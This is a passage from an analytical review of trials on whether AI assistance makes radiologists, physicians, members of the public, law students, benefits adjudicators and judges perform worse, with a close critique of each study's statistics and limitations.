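| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists scored within three points of each other when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, scored 26 points higher than the inexperienced group. Inexperienced radiologists also moved further towards wrong suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

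Dratsch and colleagues collected no readings without AI, so their experiment can't establish who lost most, although these figures are often cited as evidence that experience protects against bad advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 85% of the 12 images correctly without AI, and the beginners 50%, wrong advice would have lowered the experts' accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the beginners' by about 30. The true baselines are unknown, and beginners may well have lost more. The AI system was also simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the figures may not carry over to a real product.

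### Experts and beginners with real systems

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

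However, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did after the AI had flagged three spots with scores of 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them.

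Lower sensitivity and higher specificity both mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Everyone used the AI in that round, so something other than the AI might have made readers more reluctant to recall. A drop of 32 points in six weeks is large for such a drift, but only an experiment that varied the order could rule it out.

In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) report that specificity fell significantly for experts using AI, but not for residents, when they looked for lung opacities (nodules, masses and areas of dense lung). Three board-certified radiologists and three residents read chest X-rays of 375 patients, with CT scans as the main basis for the correct answers. The experts' specificity fell significantly at both of the AI's settings,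 a sensitive one that marked more suspicious areas and a strict one that marked fewer.

That result doesn't establish that experts are more at risk, because each group had only three people and the researchers tested the groups separately, without testing the difference between them. The same experts gained specificity when they looked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The AI's own specificity may explain why the direction changed. The figures below are averages for all six readers.

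| Finding and AI setting | AI alone | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacities, sensitive | 39.0% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Lung opacities, strict | 54.7% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Pleural effusion, sensitive | 90.6% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Pleural effusion, strict | 96.5% | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| Collapsed lung, sensitive | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Collapsed lung, strict | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

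In every row, the readers' specificity moved towards the AI's, falling where the AI raised more false alarms than they did and rising where it raised fewer. The last change is small enough to be due to chance.

At the strict setting, the experts raised more false alarms about lung opacities with AI, but they also found significantly more of the real ones. At the sensitive setting, their specificity fell significantly (p = 0.005), while their gain in sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.12). The result at the sensitive setting is the closest the experiment comes to showing that AI made experts worse.

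*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers were certain that these arteries were healthy in 63% of their ratings without the AI, but only 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with nine times without it. For the three most experienced readers, the share of certain ratings was 63% both with and without the AI.

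The beginners were therefore worse at dismissing false marks, but they became much better at finding real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans that drop could be due to chance. The AI probably made them better readers overall if a missed aneurysm is much more serious than an unnecessary scan, as most of the nine readers believed.

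AI can also make beginners less accurate on the cases that matter most, images that show disease. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), students read X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images with disease. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 9.6 points, twice the drop for all participants.

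### What older studies found about experience

Most of the recent experiments have too few readers to compare experts with beginners directly, but a larger comparison predates modern AI. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) compared 10 radiologists who had never read CT scans of the colon with 16 who had read 264 on average. All of them looked for polyps in the same 102 patients, with and without the same CAD program.

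| | Inexperienced, alone | Inexperienced, with CAD | Experienced, alone | Experienced, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 39.1% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 62.1% |
| Specificity | 94.1% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.3% |

Only the beginners had a statistically significant loss of specificity, but the two groups' losses differed by 3.4 points (−3.0 to 9.6), which could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the beginners gained more sensitivity, by 9.6 points (1.2 to 17.7). Boone and colleagues also combined the two measures into a net benefit, counting one extra patient correctly identified as worth six false alarms. By this measure, neither group did worse on average. The beginners clearly gained, and the experienced readers gained less or perhaps nothing.

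*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from 2010 to 2022 in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. AI raised sensitivity by 17.4 points among junior readers, based on three studies, and by 11 points among senior readers in the only study that reported them separately. Singh and colleagues advise against comparing the two numbers, partly because the definition of "junior" varied between studies. A radiologist with five years' experience counted as less experienced in one study, while five years was the threshold for a senior in others. In four of the five studies that counted false alarms, readers raised more with AI.

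### What newer systems change

The CAD program in the mammography reanalysis marked about a quarter of the harder cancers, so skilled readers were often right when it was wrong. They have less opportunity to outperform newer systems. The AI that Tomiyama and colleagues tested was better on its own than the average unassisted reader at telling diseased from healthy cases for all three findings. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a recent mammography system improved the average accuracy of 12 radiologists, though one or two of them could still have become less accurate. The radiologists had between four and 32 years of screening experience, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

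Developers can also adjust how readily a modern system flags findings, but there is only weak evidence so far that this protects readers from doing worse. Tomiyama and colleagues report that specificity for lung opacities was five points higher with the strict setting than with the sensitive one. But readers in the strict-setting sessions were already four points more specific before they saw the AI's marks. Compared with those baselines, the AI lowered specificity by 1.8 points at the strict setting and 2.5 points at the sensitive one.

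A more accurate AI mainly reduces the number of cases where it can mislead people. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a test set in which the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses, they would need to gain about 17 points on the other 26 to find as many cancers overall as they would alone. With an AI that misses one cancer in ten, a gain of less than four points would be enough. Experienced screening readers could then find more cancers overall with the AI but still miss some they would have caught alone.

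## Which doctors and patients did worse with chatbots?

Members of the public are the one group that trials have found to do worse on average with chatbots. They identified the likely illness less often than people who used search engines or other familiar sources. The main trials with doctors have not found a type of doctor who does worse with a chatbot, but they were poorly suited to detecting such a group. Because a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, a wrong decision can start with the user, the model or the conversation between them.

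### Doctors whose advice contained planted errors

Wrong advice from a chatbot can lower doctors' accuracy even when they have been taught how to question it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unmodified, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

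Three doctors graded the physicians' answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. They graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

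These averages include the three cases in which neither group's advice contained planted errors. If the errors affected only the other three cases, they lowered the score on those by about 28 points and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 37. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since the errors couldn't mislead those who didn't. Physicians could also read the advice before forming their own view, and Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians defer more to an LLM when they see its suggestion first.

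Like the mammography experiment with planted errors, the trial can't show whether the AI made anyone worse, because everyone used it. The researchers also chose how many errors to plant. If only one case in ten had an error, and the loss on each flawed case stayed the same, the average score would fall by less than three points.

Scores varied more among physicians with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), but this may not mean that the errors misled some physicians much more than others. The figures appear to describe scores on single cases, which would vary more in any group that had good advice on half of its cases and bad advice on the rest.

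The trial also cannot show how much the training protected the physicians, because all of them had taken the course. It does show that they were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of an additional safeguard.

### Doctors with and without a chatbot

An earlier trial included the baseline that Qazi and colleagues left out. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Of the physicians, 26 had finished their specialist training and 24 were still in it.

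The physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30). The physicians who used GPT-4 therefore missed most of a large possible gain. On average they did no worse than those without it, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 4 points.

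The physicians and GPT-4 alone did not work under quite the same conditions. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which an LLM can produce in seconds, while physicians spent about nine minutes on each case. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

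Goh and colleagues suggested training doctors to write better prompts or giving them ready-made ones. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on their result by testing a customised GPT-4 designed to work through cases with clinicians.

Some later trials have found large average gains. The dermatology assistant CORA raised physicians' accuracy by about 12 points. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a larger gain in a trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM found the diagnosis, compared with none of the 34 students without one. The LLM can hardly have hindered anyone on that case, though it could have hindered some decisions on the others.

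Better models are at most part of the reason these results differ from those of Goh and colleagues. The students were less experienced than Goh's physicians and worked on specialist cases that few of them could solve alone, so they had more to gain. CORA's users answered multiple-choice questions, which are easier to put to an LLM than an open-ended case.

### Members of the public

The best evidence that chatbots made a group worse comes from an Oxford-led trial by Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever sources they normally would. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops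 a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

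Chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying the condition, although Nature Asia describes both results as no better than the control group's. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used a search engine identified it more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says the difference is statistically meaningful. Some users must therefore have been less likely to name the condition with a chatbot than with their usual resources.

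Chatbot users were worse at naming the condition than a control group in which most people searched the web. Someone who would otherwise have looked nothing up might still have gained from a chatbot. People's safety also depends more on the action they choose than on naming the condition. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and there is no clear evidence that they were worse.

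The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. People often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that users often didn't know what information the models needed. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, which users had trouble telling apart.

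Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Science News describes two people who asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Mahdi says nobody knows why such changes have so large an effect, but here the second person left out the sudden onset, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. People who don't know which details matter may therefore be most at risk, though these results don't test that.

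Users also sometimes ignored a chatbot's correct diagnosis. This helps explain why they did so much worse than the models alone, but it can't by itself explain why they did worse than people with a search engine, because ignoring good advice leaves a person no worse off than getting none. Misleading answers could explain that difference, and so could time spent talking to the chatbot instead of searching the web.

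The participants acted out written scenarios, and patients with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models also date from 2024. Mahdi argues that the models already had the medical knowledge and that the problem was how people and the models interacted, so more knowledge alone would not solve it. A newer model that asks about missing details might do better, but only a trial with real users could show that.

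### Chatbots in working clinics

Field evidence is more reassuring but less precise. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, make most of the decisions in these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an assistant called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the officers' notes during each visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Officers didn't have to ask it anything, so they avoided one of the difficulties the British participants had.

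The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (plausible range 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the AI is unlikely to have made patients much worse off on average.

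The trial was too small to detect rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in these events could take more than 100,000 patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes evidence on the safety of these tools in low-resource primary care as scarce.

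Patients may have done worse on one secondary measure, because officers with the AI were slightly less likely to identify people as at risk of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 0.88, 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had already helped officers recognise some of these people as having diabetes. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

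An expert panel also compared the AI's advice with what officers did in 1,000 visits that had triggered a red signal, which marks a critical concern. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 visits, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response to the advice unjustified in 716 visits.

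At least 634 of those 716 responses involved advice the panel considered safe, since only 82 pieces of advice fell into the other categories. Most were probably failures to act fully on good advice. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance in these visits, and it may have reduced the benefit to patients.

The panel members also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan (odds ratio about 1.7 for each). These ratios may overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes.

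There is less field evidence on chatbots that talk directly to patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital where physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or expand on up to six. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study can't show whether any would have done better without it.

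### Results for types of user

These trials mostly report averages, and the few that break down their results don't identify a type of doctor or patient who did worse.

| Trial | Comparison without the AI | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | None | Averages for physicians with flawed and unmodified advice |
| Goh and colleagues | Other physicians | Averages, overall and by training and experience with ChatGPT |
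| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | Other students | Averages, overall and by case |
| Oxford-led trial (Nature Asia) | Other people with their usual resources | Averages |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Other clinical officers | Averages, overall and by type of patient, time of visit and clinic |
| Chanda and colleagues | The same physicians | Averages and a change in score for each physician |

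Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 changed scores by −0.5 points (−8 to 7) for physicians who used ChatGPT less than monthly and by +5 points (−7 to 16) for more frequent users. These estimates don't establish that only practised users benefit, because the confidence intervals imply a range of roughly −8 to 19 for the 5.5-point gap between them. The estimates were +3 points for physicians still in training and +0.5 for those who had finished. Each of these comparisons had only 9 to 16 physicians on either side, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

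In Kenya, the effect of the AI did not vary detectably with patients' age, sex or time of visit. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. The other two are not good evidence of harm, because the estimates for single clinics are very uncertain. The statistical model also pulls these estimates towards the overall average, so the clinics may differ more than the estimates suggest.

Agweyu and colleagues do not report separate effects for more and less experienced officers, and their data could not have shown which individual officers the AI made worse. Each officer saw about 91 patients in the main analysis, and about two of those patients had a treatment failure. Even if all officers were equally good and saw the same number of patients, about one in seven officers would have no failures by chance, and about one in eight would have four or more.

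## Which law students, lawyers and judges did worse with AI?

The widely reported finding that AI lowers the best law students' grades comes from an exam study in which those grades would probably have fallen even without AI. Later randomised trials found that AI improved legal work on average, though one suggests that strong students can make a good draft worse by revising it with AI. Trials with benefits officials and judges have not identified a type of official who does worse with AI. The trials of legal work tested students, so they are only indirect evidence about practising lawyers.

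### The fall at the top of the class

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4. The 48 students came from two University of Minnesota courses, introductory American law and insurance law. They took their actual final exam without AI and then a different final with GPT-4 (Reuters, reposted in Practice Source's *No Kidding! .. Low-performing law students scored higher on final exams*). Before the second exam, they learned how to prompt GPT-4 for legal analysis (JD Journal, *AI's Impact on Law Students' Exam Performance*, 2023).

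GPT-4 raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained about 45 points and those at the top lost about 20. Both news reports call these percentage points, but *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), a later article by the same two researchers and a colleague, describes them as percentile points. A percentile is a position in a ranking, so a student who drops from the 90th percentile to the 70th has lost 20 percentile points. If marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, that drop is equivalent to less than four marks. Elsewhere, the article describes the result for top students more cautiously, as "no effect or a slightly negative effect".

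Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern, and *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) includes it in a model of exams taken without AI. How far top students fall depends on the correlation between their scores on the two exams, which ranges from 0 (one score doesn't help predict the other) to 1 (the scores agree perfectly).

The table below shows how much of the reported change luck could explain if scores follow a bell curve and the best and worst students were the top and bottom fifths of the class. The last two columns show what remains of the reported 20-point loss and 45-point gain after subtracting the change due to luck.

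| Correlation between the exams | Movement towards the middle from luck alone | Loss left at the top | Gain left at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points | 0 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 12 points | 8 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 4 points | 16 | 41 |

The gain among the weakest students is too large for luck to explain, but the loss among the strongest could be mostly or entirely luck. Students' scores on two exams in the same course might be closely correlated, in which case some of the loss would be real. But with 48 students, the top fifth is only about ten people, so even a loss of 16 points would be uncertain.

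According to Choi and colleagues, Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged several limitations in how they measured the effect of starting skill. Choi and colleagues also cite the exam study as an example of research with imperfectly matched groups. The study would have needed similar students who took both finals without AI, or a measure of skill besides the first final, such as grades from earlier courses, to separate the effect of GPT-4 from luck.

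The order of the exams could also have contributed. Everyone used GPT-4 on the second exam, and if that exam didn't count towards their grade, the students who had worked hardest for the first may have reduced their effort the most.

Schwarcz told Reuters that GPT-4 may have made top students lazier, or less inclined to assess a problem independently once the AI had framed it for them. Either could plausibly lower a strong student's marks, but the exam results can't show that either happened.

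Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. With basic prompts it performed like a mediocre student, but with the best prompts it outscored both the average student and the average student using AI. Many students therefore missed a possible gain, but that doesn't mean AI harmed them.

### A trial with a comparison group

In the summer of 2023, Choi and colleagues ran a randomised trial that allowed for regression to the mean. Fifty-nine Minnesota law students and recent graduates completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. They drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract with a house painter, a section of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client on a product warning.

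One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Both groups first had about two hours of video training, which told them to assess each assignment themselves before using GPT-4. The researchers graded the work on a 4-point scale without knowing who had written it or whether the writer had used AI.

To find out whether GPT-4 helped weaker students more, Choi and colleagues examined how well a student's grade on one task predicted their grade on another. When students did both tasks without AI, the slope was 0.66, meaning that students who scored one grade point higher on the first task scored, on average, 0.66 points higher on the second. If GPT-4 evens out performance, the slope should be flatter when students have it for the second task.

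| Second task | Average effect of GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) | Slope without GPT-4 | Slope with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Contract | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Employee handbook | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Client memo | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The slope was significantly flatter with GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, the two tasks on which it helped most. Choi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 helped the weakest students most and gave the best little or no benefit. But the averages and slopes imply that, for the complaint, the lines with and without GPT-4 cross at a grade of about 3.3, or B+, so students who scored above that on other tasks would be expected to write a worse complaint with GPT-4.

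However, the two slopes for each task compare its grades with grades on different tasks. Students who wrote the complaint without GPT-4 had also written the contract without it, so the slope of 0.66 measures how well contract grades predict complaint grades. Students who wrote the complaint with GPT-4 had done only the handbook and the memo without it, so the slope of 0.16 measures how well those two grades predict complaint grades.

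Comparing the slopes makes sense only if grades on each task predict grades on the others equally well. Choi and colleagues state this assumption, but their results are evidence against it. Without AI, complaint and contract grades predicted each other fairly well, while handbook and memo grades predicted each other poorly. Complaints and contracts may require a drafting skill that the handbook and the memo barely test. If so, the slope would be flatter in the GPT-4 group even if GPT-4 had no effect.

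The researchers also collected first-semester grades for both groups. Using those grades to measure skill in both conditions would avoid the problem. As it stands, the trial is weak evidence that GPT-4 evens out performance, and weaker evidence that it harms the best students.

GPT-4 also reduced the average time on each task by 12% to 32%. The instructions told students to stop as soon as they would be comfortable submitting the work to a supervisor, and they were paid a flat $300, so some may have used GPT-4 to finish sooner instead of writing a better memo. The students also had to write their own prompts, unlike those in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025), who received ready-made summaries or highlighting of legal complaints.

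### Newer models

Better models seem to have made AI more useful for legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to work with no AI or with one of two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, or Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. There were 127 students, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*.

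Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 had barely done. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts or sources. The strongest students could still have done worse, because these results are averages.

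Strong students now have fewer chances to outperform the AI, so deferring to it should harm them less. At the University of Maryland, GPT-4-turbo's answers to law exams would have earned grades between B+ and D, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025). Three semesters later, OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, on the same grading curve as the students. Progress on these exams may have slowed since then. GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better than o3 when the Maryland researchers repeated the experiment in 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*.

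Even a model that writes A+ answers can mislead a student who is better informed on a particular point. One of o3's weaker grades was in administrative law, because its training data didn't include Loper Bright, the case in which the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, one of the subject's central precedents. A student who had kept up with the course would have lost marks by trusting o3 on that point. Retrieval tools like Vincent AI reduce this risk by looking up current sources.

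### Using AI first, and using it last

The most recent trial found a gain from using AI to understand legal materials and a possible loss from using it to revise. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran it at the University of Minnesota in autumn 2025 with about 100 upper-level students, whose assignment had four stages:

1. Students read a fixed set of legal materials and summarised the rules.
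2. They answered multiple-choice questions about the materials.
3. They wrote a memo applying the rules to a new situation.
4. They revised the memo for a client.

Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first stage and half worked without AI. Nobody used AI in the second and third stages, and everybody used it in the fourth. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the trial therefore compared using AI from the start with using it only as a final editor.

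Gemini was a strong model for this work. In a separate study of LLMs as legal tutors, law professors preferred its answers to those of human instructors in about 76% of comparisons (Salinas, 2026). In the Minnesota trial, students who used it to summarise the rules did 50% to 70% better than those who worked alone, and finished sooner (Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*).

These students did better in the third stage, after they lost access to Gemini, although the researchers had expected them to do worse because they would have absorbed less of the material. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for how well students did in the first stage. He concludes that Gemini helped them understand the rules and that they retained that understanding. His reading is reasonable, but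 if students could consult their summaries while writing the memo, better notes may have helped as much as better understanding. The experiment took three hours, so it doesn't show how years of AI use affect a lawyer's skills.

The possible harm appeared in the fourth stage, when students revised their memos with AI. The researchers had expected every memo to improve, and the weaker ones often did, but students who had written strong memos without AI tended to submit worse ones. TaxProf Blog links this decline to bringing AI in early, but the decline occurred during the final revision, when both groups were using AI.

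Schwarcz suspects that tired students, with only about 20 minutes left, deferred too much to the AI. The AI may have made their wording vaguer or more repetitive, which people easily miss in their own writing because they already know what they meant. He calls this explanation speculation.

Regression to the mean is less of a problem here than in the exam study, because a student who happens to write an unusually good memo then revises that same memo. But a memo that a grader marked too generously will still tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing in it has changed. The best memos also have the least room to improve.

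A more serious limitation is that nobody revised without AI. If the decline is real, strong students would have done better to submit their memos unrevised. We don't know whether they would have done better revising without AI, because a tired person can also make a good memo worse alone. A fair test would randomly assign students with similar memos to revise with AI, revise without it or not revise at all.

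It is therefore unclear whether strong students do worse with newer models, partly because it was never well established that they did worse with GPT-4. The result on revision is the best reason to keep looking for such a loss. It also suggests that the risk depends on the stage of the work, since the same model helped students who used it to understand the law.

### Benefits officials in Colorado

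*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI tool did not improve the work of eight Colorado adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify for unemployment benefits, even though it was popular with them. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and then drafted questions, which adjudicators could edit, delete or add to. It ran on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, because the claims data could not leave the agency's computing environment.

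The adjudicators worked on 200 past claims in which the employee had quit. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the adjudicators had completed with the tool.

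All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be chance. They asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 instead of 3.8), but the reviewers showed no clear preference for either set of questionnaires across 750 comparisons (p = 0.37).

Without a control group, the tool would have looked better than it was. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial with no backlog to clear.

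The tool probably helped two of the adjudicators, who said in a survey that it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires the pair wrote with it. They had also strongly favoured colleagues' questionnaires over those the pair wrote without the tool, but that gap disappeared when the pair used it. For five other adjudicators, who said the tool helped rarely or sometimes, reviewers found no clear difference in quality.

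Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools may help less experienced adjudicators most. The survey answers can't establish that, because people gave them after using the tool, and they measured how helpful people found it, not how experienced they were. People who had just gained from the tool were more likely to say it helped. The agency would need to know who benefits before handing out the tool, which it could predict, for example, from years of service or the quality of earlier work.

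None of the results suggest that AI made any of the five adjudicators worse, although it could have done so without the results showing it. Reviewers always compared the work of two different adjudicators on a claim, so each adjudicator's results depended partly on the other's work. The trial also measured the quality of the questions, and a poor question doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about benefits.

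Magesh and colleagues found little sign that adjudicators accepted the model's draft questionnaires uncritically. The adjudicators sent the draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's drafts, so the editing improved them.

### Trial judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges found that AI helped courts resolve more cases, but its main results can't show whether it made individual judges worse. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of all those in the country, to three groups:

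| Group | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AI with targeted training | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| AI with generic training | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | No | The same general course |

JudgeGPT is an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with LLMs before the experiment. Targeted training roughly quadrupled their use of the assistant compared with the general course.

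Districts with more judges in the targeted-training group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether the extra speed had lowered quality. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing scored slightly higher on an LLM-based measure that experts had validated. The judges did not report working longer hours.

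The court records count cases by district, so some judges could have become slower despite the overall gain. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of quality. Someone who wrongly loses a case may not have the money to appeal, and a well-written judgment can discourage an appeal even if its reasoning is wrong. The results are good evidence against a large average decline, but a small group of judges could have made worse decisions without changing a district's figures much.

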